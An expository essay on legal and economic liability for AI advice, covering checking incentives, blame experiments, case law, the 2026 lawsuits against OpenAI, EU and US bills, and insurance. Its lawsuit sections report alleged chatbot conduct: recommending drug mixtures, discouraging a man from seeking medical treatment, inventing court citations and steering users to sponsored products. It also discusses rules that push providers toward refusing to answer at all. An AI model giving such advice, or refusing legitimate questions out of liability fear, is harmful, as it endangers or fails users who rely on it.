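A doctor who is liable for harm from an AI's advice checks that advice. If the doctor can leave the damages to the developer, the doctor does better not to check, and the patient is five times as likely to be harmed. Hallucinations that checks miss complicate the argument for making the doctor liable, because someone also has to bear the losses they cause, and only the developer can make them rarer.

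Making the doctor liable gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy, because doctors in this model can't observe how much it has invested and so won't pay more for a better system. If the developer is liable, each additional percentage point of reliability saves it $30 in expected damages per use when doctors don't check and $6 when they do, so better checking by doctors can lead to a less accurate AI.

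De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best liability rule may change as AI improves. While an AI still needs checking, making the professional liable can be better. Once it is accurate enough that nobody would check it under either rule, developer liability is better because it still encourages improvement. If buyers could observe accuracy directly, making the professional liable would encourage both checking and improvement. Trustworthy public test results would therefore weaken the case for developer liability.

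They also argue that developer liability can make professionals use AI less. A doctor with a reputation to protect may avoid the AI altogether because he foresees that he won't bother to check its advice once someone else pays the damages. This doesn't seem to follow from the model. Moving the damages to the developer leaves the doctor with all the options he had before and makes none of them worse for him. If it was worthwhile for him to use the AI and check its advice when he was liable, it still is.

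However, developer liability can also reduce adoption by raising the price the developer must charge. Suppose the AI in the example is reliable only 20% of the time. A liable doctor would still gain about $200 by using it and checking its answers. If the developer is liable, the doctor won't check, and the developer expects to pay $2,400 in damages per use. The doctor would pay at most $1,680 for the AI, so the developer won't sell it unless it can cheaply make the AI more reliable.

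A compromise is to make the developer liable only if the professional checked the answer. This resembles a negligence rule, and it keeps professionals careful without freeing the developer from liability. But professionals may check only to escape liability, even when the check won't change what they do, as doctors do in defensive medicine. They must also be able to prove that they checked, and sometimes what they found. If the AI becomes so accurate that nobody checks it, the developer escapes liability and loses its reason to improve the AI.

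Splitting the damages between the professional and the developer gives each of them part of the incentive to prevent harm. As the professional's share rises, he checks more carefully and the developer invests less.

### Who gets the blame

These models assume that courts can assign damages as the rule specifies. But juries and the public have their own views about who is at fault when a person follows an AI's advice.

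*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that urged one choice or the other. Then 633 Americans judged the decisions. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

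| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| A person advised selfishness | 4.4 |
| An AI advised selfishness | 4.3 |
| A person advised generosity | 6.2 |
| An AI advised generosity | 6.0 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or an AI. Ignoring generous advice increased the punishment. An inspector who blames a chatbot for his mistake might therefore get some sympathy, but no more than if he blamed a colleague. He might be treated more harshly if the chatbot had warned him.

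The judges also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (only the decision-maker was responsible) to 100 (only the advisor was). When people had followed selfish advice, the average was 38 for a human advisor and 36 for an AI, so judges held the decision-maker mostly responsible in both cases. The difference is small, and Leib and colleagues treat it as exploratory. Judges could punish only the decision-maker, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would have divided a fine. The experiment also concerned selfishness, and people may judge a careless mistake differently.

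*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studied mock jurors and found that blame can shift from an AI system to the person using it, who usually has less money than the company that deployed it. The victim may then be unable to collect the full award. Suppose a jury awards the homeowner $10,000 and assigns 60% of the blame to an inspector who has only $2,000 and 40% to the company that deployed his chatbot. If each pays only its own share, she gets $4,000 from the company but only $2,000 of the $6,000 the inspector owes.

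The study proposes joint and several liability for such cases, which would let her collect the full amount from either party. The company would pay the missing $4,000 and would have more reason to prevent the mistake. But it would also pay for some of the inspector's carelessness. If it can't supervise inspectors or charge them for the risk, it may stop its chatbot from answering questions about roofs.

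## Liability for AI advice in current law, pending bills and insurance

The models in the previous section assume that a court can make somebody pay for bad advice. In practice, that depends on how the law classifies the advice. If a ladder collapses under the homeowner, she can sue its maker without showing that the maker was careless, because a ladder is a product. If an inspector misjudges her roof, she normally has to prove that he was careless, because an inspection is a service. If she misjudges the roof herself after reading a book about roofs, she will probably get nothing from the publisher, because courts treat a book's contents as speech. A chatbot's answer has something in common with a product, a service and speech.

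### Product, service or speech

In the leading American case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the American publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two people had relied on the book to identify safe mushrooms, became critically ill, and both needed liver transplants. The judges held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to check it. They feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing useful ideas.

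Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products when pilots relied on faulty ones, and the *Winter* court accepted this because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. It considered a mushroom guide more like a book on how to use a compass. The court also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do. An app that misidentifies the mushroom in a photograph seems to meet that test, but, like the guide, it only provides information about mushrooms.

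The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in the *Krone* case in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbalist's tip to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the tip was a service, separate from the paper it was printed on, so the newspaper was not a defective product.

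The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product however it is supplied, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. But according to the directive's explanatory recitals, information, such as the contents of e-books and media files, is not a product. A chatbot is software that produces information, so a court could decide either that information harmed the homeowner, as it harmed the newspaper's reader, or that the software malfunctioned when it assessed her photograph. The second reading seems better, because a diagnostic program also causes harm through what it displays, and the directive would achieve little if it excluded such programs. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this point.

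In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a boy who killed himself sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists this among several recent cases in which courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims never reached a jury.

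Design is hard to separate from ideas when the product is advice. If a chatbot tells one homeowner that her rotten roof is sound, the mistake looks like a wrong opinion, but it looks like a design defect if the chatbot tells every owner of a flat roof the same thing because nobody tested it on flat roofs. Lawyers for people who received bad advice therefore have a reason to examine how the chatbot was tested or trained, which is also what the provider would have to change.

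### Claims that do not depend on the label

Negligent misstatement is a legal claim for careless advice in any form. The claimant has to show that the advisor owed her a duty of care and carelessly told her something untrue, and that she suffered a loss because she reasonably relied on it.

Jake Moffatt won such a case against Air Canada in 2024. After his grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). British Columbia's small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It also saw no reason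 why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was right and another wrong.

The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt's case was also unusually easy because the chatbot was answering for the airline about the airline's own fares. A homeowner who asks a general chatbot about her roof would find it harder to show that the provider owed her a duty, or that she reasonably relied on an answer that came with a warning to check it.

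Courts disagree about how far warnings about AI errors protect companies from liability. In June 2026, a German court held Google responsible for its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders report that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. In 2025, a judge in Georgia ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. Walters lost partly because ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact.

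Defamation law protects the people that advice is about. If a chatbot wrongly tells the homeowner that a local roofer has a fraud conviction, the roofer can sue for defamation but she can't, even if she hires somebody worse because of it. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender.

American providers might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. Schneier and Sanders argue that an AI summary is closer to a newspaper article, because the system rewrites its sources instead of passing them on. Their argument is even stronger for a chatbot that gives the homeowner a new answer about her own roof.

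### The 2026 lawsuits over medical advice

Three lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026 concern medical advice from ChatGPT. No court has found any of their allegations proved.

The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports their allegation that on the day of his overdose ChatGPT recommended a mixture of two drugs and suggested that he could add a third.

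Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July. He says he spent months asking ChatGPT about worsening symptoms, and it discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes this as reportedly the first claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, although Nelson's family had made a similar one two months earlier. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) also lists as defendants OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees and investors it does not yet identify. If such claims against individuals succeeded, the people who make decisions about a model would have a personal stake in its advice.

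In October, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News) reported on a lawsuit by David Rosenthal of Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was later hospitalised with mental health problems.

Winters argues that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, OpenAI replies that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Winters's argument might spare a plaintiff from proving what a careful chatbot would have said. But it is a crude incentive to give good advice, because licensing laws regulate who gives advice, not whether the advice is right. A correct diagnosis could violate these laws as easily as a wrong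 one, and the surest way for a provider to comply is to refuse to answer.

### What professionals have to check

The law is more settled when a professional passes on an AI's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but he fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to *Acting with AI*, he found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and kept defending the citations after others questioned them.

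How much a professional must check AI advice depends on the task. The American Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 that the right amount of checking varies with the tool and how they use it. A lawyer can discover an invented court decision in minutes, but an inspector can confirm a chatbot's opinion about hidden rot only by inspecting the roof again. A court would judge the inspector against what a reasonable inspector would have done. If good inspectors come to rely on AI to spot rot in photographs, a court may one day find an inspector careless for never consulting it.

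*Acting with AI* proposes treating cases in which a person follows an AI's recommendations much like malpractice or negligent misrepresentation by a human consultant. Courts would use the conversation record to find out who introduced the mistake. If the inspector told the chatbot that the roof was two years old when it was twenty, the record would show that the mistake was his.

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), the concern behind the law is that courts might struggle to hold anyone responsible for behaviour that nobody could foresee. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the loss, or that somebody else was also at fault.

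### Europe in December 2026

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Chatbots released earlier stay under the old rules unless an update substantially changes them.

An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or EU representative can be liable too. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume that a product was defective if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules help claimants when only the provider can see the logs. Companies can't exclude their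 liability by contract, though a court may reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, which are the most common result of bad advice, so it would not cover Moffatt's lost discount. If a chatbot tells a homeowner that her rotten roof is sound and rain ruins her ceiling, she has suffered property damage and may have a claim. If it tells her to replace a sound roof for $15,000, she has lost only money and has no claim under the directive. A provider that worried only about this directive would therefore have a reason to recommend roof replacements too often.

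For financial losses, Europeans must rely on national contract and negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal matters less for advice because the proposal's recitals excluded cases in which an AI only advised a person who then made the decision, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than harm without AI. The Commission underestimated how hard it can be to find out why a model gave a particular answer.

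### Bills in the United States

The US government's position has shifted during 2026. A White House framework, as summarised by The Fulcrum, warned Congress against open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and other officials prefer to rely on existing law. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland 2026) finds few precedents on whether the developer or the user pays, or on how careful developers have to be.

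The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what, and under what standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate) | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Harm from negligent design, negligent failure to warn or a broken express warranty; strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
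| CLAIM Act (House) | Developers | Harm caused by AI agents, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| RISE Act (Senate) | The professional who used the AI | Errors in professional services, under existing malpractice law; the developer is immune | Introduced June 2025, not passed |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Failure to design against catastrophic risks | In negotiation in September 2026, no text published |
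| Trump America AI Act (Senate) | Developers and deployers | Foreseeable harm, under a duty of care | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Companies that develop or distribute chatbots | Injury to users, even with all reasonable care | In an Assembly committee |

The AI LEAD Act would do most to settle how the law classifies AI systems, because it would declare them to be products. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill prescribes no particular safety steps and relies on liability to encourage developers to take precautions. It would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, according to the committee's section-by-section guide. That would help people whom bad advice has already injured, but it can't affect how careful anyone was before the law passed. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings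 seem to draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is stricter, but it may not cover ordinary advice. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents. That description fits a stranger whose computer is broken into by an agent better than a user who follows a chatbot's advice about a roof.

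The RISE Act takes the opposite approach. Under the text on congress.wiki, a developer would be immune when a "learned professional" such as a doctor makes an error while using its AI to serve a client, except in cases such as fraud or knowing misrepresentation. In the economic model of doctors and hallucinations described earlier, such a rule makes doctors check the AI's advice but gives the developer no reason to improve it unless buyers can see how accurate it is. The bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to publish documents about how the AI works and where it fails in order to receive immunity. For this to work, the documents would have to let doctors tell a better system from a worse one. The bill would neither help the homeowner when she consults a chatbot herself nor take away her claim against its provider.

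The Senate duty-of-care draft has little to do with everyday advice. Its negotiators are concerned with catastrophes such as biological and nuclear threats, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But the draft would override state AI laws, and if that included rules on chatbots, the homeowner could lose a state remedy without gaining a federal one. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the Trump America AI Act, a separate draft, would also override some state laws but let states give people greater protection.

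Any federal bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November. They may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### State rules on licensed advice

Some states have focused on advice that normally requires a licence. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois went further in 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

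The New Jersey bill combines a rule of this kind with strict liability. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would bar providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice and set civil penalties of $5,000 for each violation of its specific requirements. Users could sue for their actual losses and legal costs. The bill cleared its first committee on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention.

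These rules differ in what they lead a provider to change. A provider can comply with California's law by rewording its answers without improving their medical content. Illinois's ban removes good advice along with bad. Of the three, only strict liability for injuries rewards a provider for making its answers more accurate, though it can also reward refusing to answer, as the previous section explained.

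Contracts can weaken any of these rules. A chatbot's terms of service may cap what users can recover or require them to use private arbitration, and a large developer may make smaller deployers promise to cover its losses. The AI LEAD Act has a section on unconscionable limits to liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has drafted a model bill that would void promises to cover the most advanced developers' losses and bar forced arbitration and liability waivers.

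### The case for leaving the risk with users

Opponents of provider liability argue that users can often avoid harm more easily than providers can. A user knows which medicines she takes and whether a leak is above an empty garage, and she decides whether to act on the advice. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues more broadly that the AI LEAD Act and another bill would set back American AI and the economy.

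Whether users can prevent a loss more cheaply than the provider depends on the mistake. Suppose 10,000 owners of flat roofs consult a chatbot that gives 2% of them bad advice, and each of those 200 people loses $5,000, for a total of $1 million. If every owner paid $300 for a second opinion, they would spend $3 million to prevent that loss. No owner would find this worthwhile, since her expected loss is only $100. If the provider could fix the fault for $200,000, it should, but only liability or the fear of losing customers gives it a reason to.

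Suppose the advice is wrong because the owner didn't mention that the roof had already leaked twice. She could easily have prevented the loss, while the provider would have had to ask every user a long list of questions. Courts can already reduce her damages to reflect her share of the blame. The fact that a user could easily have prevented a loss is therefore a better argument for shared fault than for provider immunity. This argument is also weaker for advice than for most products, since people usually ask for advice because they can't judge the matter themselves.

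Schneier and Sanders also reply that if a company were liable for its human doctors' mistakes but not for its AI's, it would have a reason to replace the doctors even if the AI were worse. They say they are fine with the possibility that liability would make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. But their argument assumes that people would otherwise see a human professional. Many would get no advice, and in the experiment on everyday decisions described earlier, people did better with a flattering chatbot than with no chatbot.

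They also calculate that Google's AI summaries could produce 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This is an overestimate, because it assumes every search produces a summary. Most errors harm nobody. But even one successful claim for every million errors would mean more than a thousand claims a day, so it matters a great deal whether the law requires perfect answers or reasonable care.

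### A duty of loyalty

Most of these claims require the claimant to prove a loss. If a booking assistant steers a traveller towards a more expensive sponsored flight, the extra fare is too small to sue over. A fiduciary duty, which obliges an advisor to put the client's interests first, suits this problem better. Trustees and lawyers owe this duty, and one who secretly takes a commission generally has to hand it over even if the client can't show a loss.

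In 2016, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should owe similar duties to users who trust them with their data. The proposal for a developer's duty of loyalty, mentioned at the start, applies this idea to AI. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's version in 2019, arguing that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders and that a company whose profits depend on advertising can't easily put its users first. Their objection is stronger against chatbots funded by sponsors than against those funded by subscriptions.

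The US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed in 2017 that registered automated advisers owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human ones. Publishers of general investment newsletters are exempt because they don't tailor advice to individual clients, as the Supreme Court explained in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). A chatbot that asks about a user's savings and then suggests a portfolio seems closer to an adviser than to a newsletter. Enforcement would still be difficult, because a bias toward certain products may come from the model's training and be harder to detect than a human adviser's commission, which appears in the accounts.

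### How insurers could price the quality of advice

Insurance can pay the homeowner when her inspector can't, but it weakens his reason to be careful if every inspector pays the same premium.

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models this for professionals who use AI and promise to compensate clients for mistakes they fail to catch. For example, suppose an AI misjudges one roof in ten. A firm whose inspectors have kept up their skills catches 80% of those errors, and a firm whose inspectors have lost them catches 30%. The skilled firm gives bad advice on 2% of roofs and the unskilled firm on 7%. Each firm promises clients $10,000 per missed error, and clients can always prove their case.

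The table shows what the promise costs each firm per roof if an insurer covers 80% of it. It assumes equal numbers of the two kinds of firm and leaves out the insurer's own costs.

| Insurance | Skilled firm | Unskilled firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $700 | $500 |
| 80% covered, same premium for everyone | $400 | $500 | $100 |
| 80% covered, audit identifies the kind of firm half the time | $300 | $600 | $300 |
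| 80% covered, audit always identifies it | $200 | $700 | $500 |

The difference is what a firm saves by keeping its inspectors in practice. It also makes the promise informative, since a client can infer skill from a promise only if an unskilled firm would find it too expensive to make. An insurer that charges every firm the same premium removes most of that saving and most of what clients can learn from the promise. Bauer proves that extra cover from an insurer that never audits does not widen the range of jobs for which clients can use a given promise to tell good firms from bad ones. If the audit results become public, clients can rely on them directly and learn little more from the promise. The findings are purely theoretical, and real audits may be poor at detecting whether an inspector could still catch an AI's mistakes.

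Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI liability and to exclude it from other policies. Bauer cites new policies with limits in the tens of millions of dollars per organisation, and exclusions for generative AI that American general liability policies began to carry in January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage. Careless professional advice usually falls under a separate policy, and in 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for such policies that applies to claims arising from any use of AI. An inspector whose policy had that exclusion would have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes himself. He might check its answers more carefully, stop using it or hide that he uses it, and a homeowner with a large claim might not be able to collect.

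Shared mistakes are one reason for insurers to be wary. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 inspectors, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim this year. It expects to pay $100,000. If the inspectors make mistakes independently, it will rarely have to pay more than twice that. If they all use the same model, and the model has a 1% chance of a fault that leads to a claim against every inspector, the expected cost is the same but the insurer could owe $10 million at once. It therefore has to hold much more capital for the second group and charge higher premiums to cover the cost of holding it.

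Some of the new policies tie cover to measured performance. In 2025, the Financial Times reported on a policy that the start-up Armilla had developed with insurers at Lloyd's of London to cover companies against costly chatbot mistakes. It pays if a chatbot performs worse than expected, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer does not trigger a payment. The insurer therefore has a reason to measure accuracy before it sells cover and to notice when an update makes the chatbot worse. However, the policy would not pay for the mistakes of a chatbot that was right only 85% of the time from the start, because it would be performing as expected.

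Insurers have few settled claims over AI advice to use in setting premiums, whereas car insurers have data on millions of past accidents. Those few claims may also concern models that companies have since replaced. An insurer that wants to charge less for better advice will therefore have to rely on tests of the current model, and the independent audits described earlier could supply some of them. Without such tests, insurers can more easily charge every chatbot provider the same premium or exclude AI from coverage altogether.
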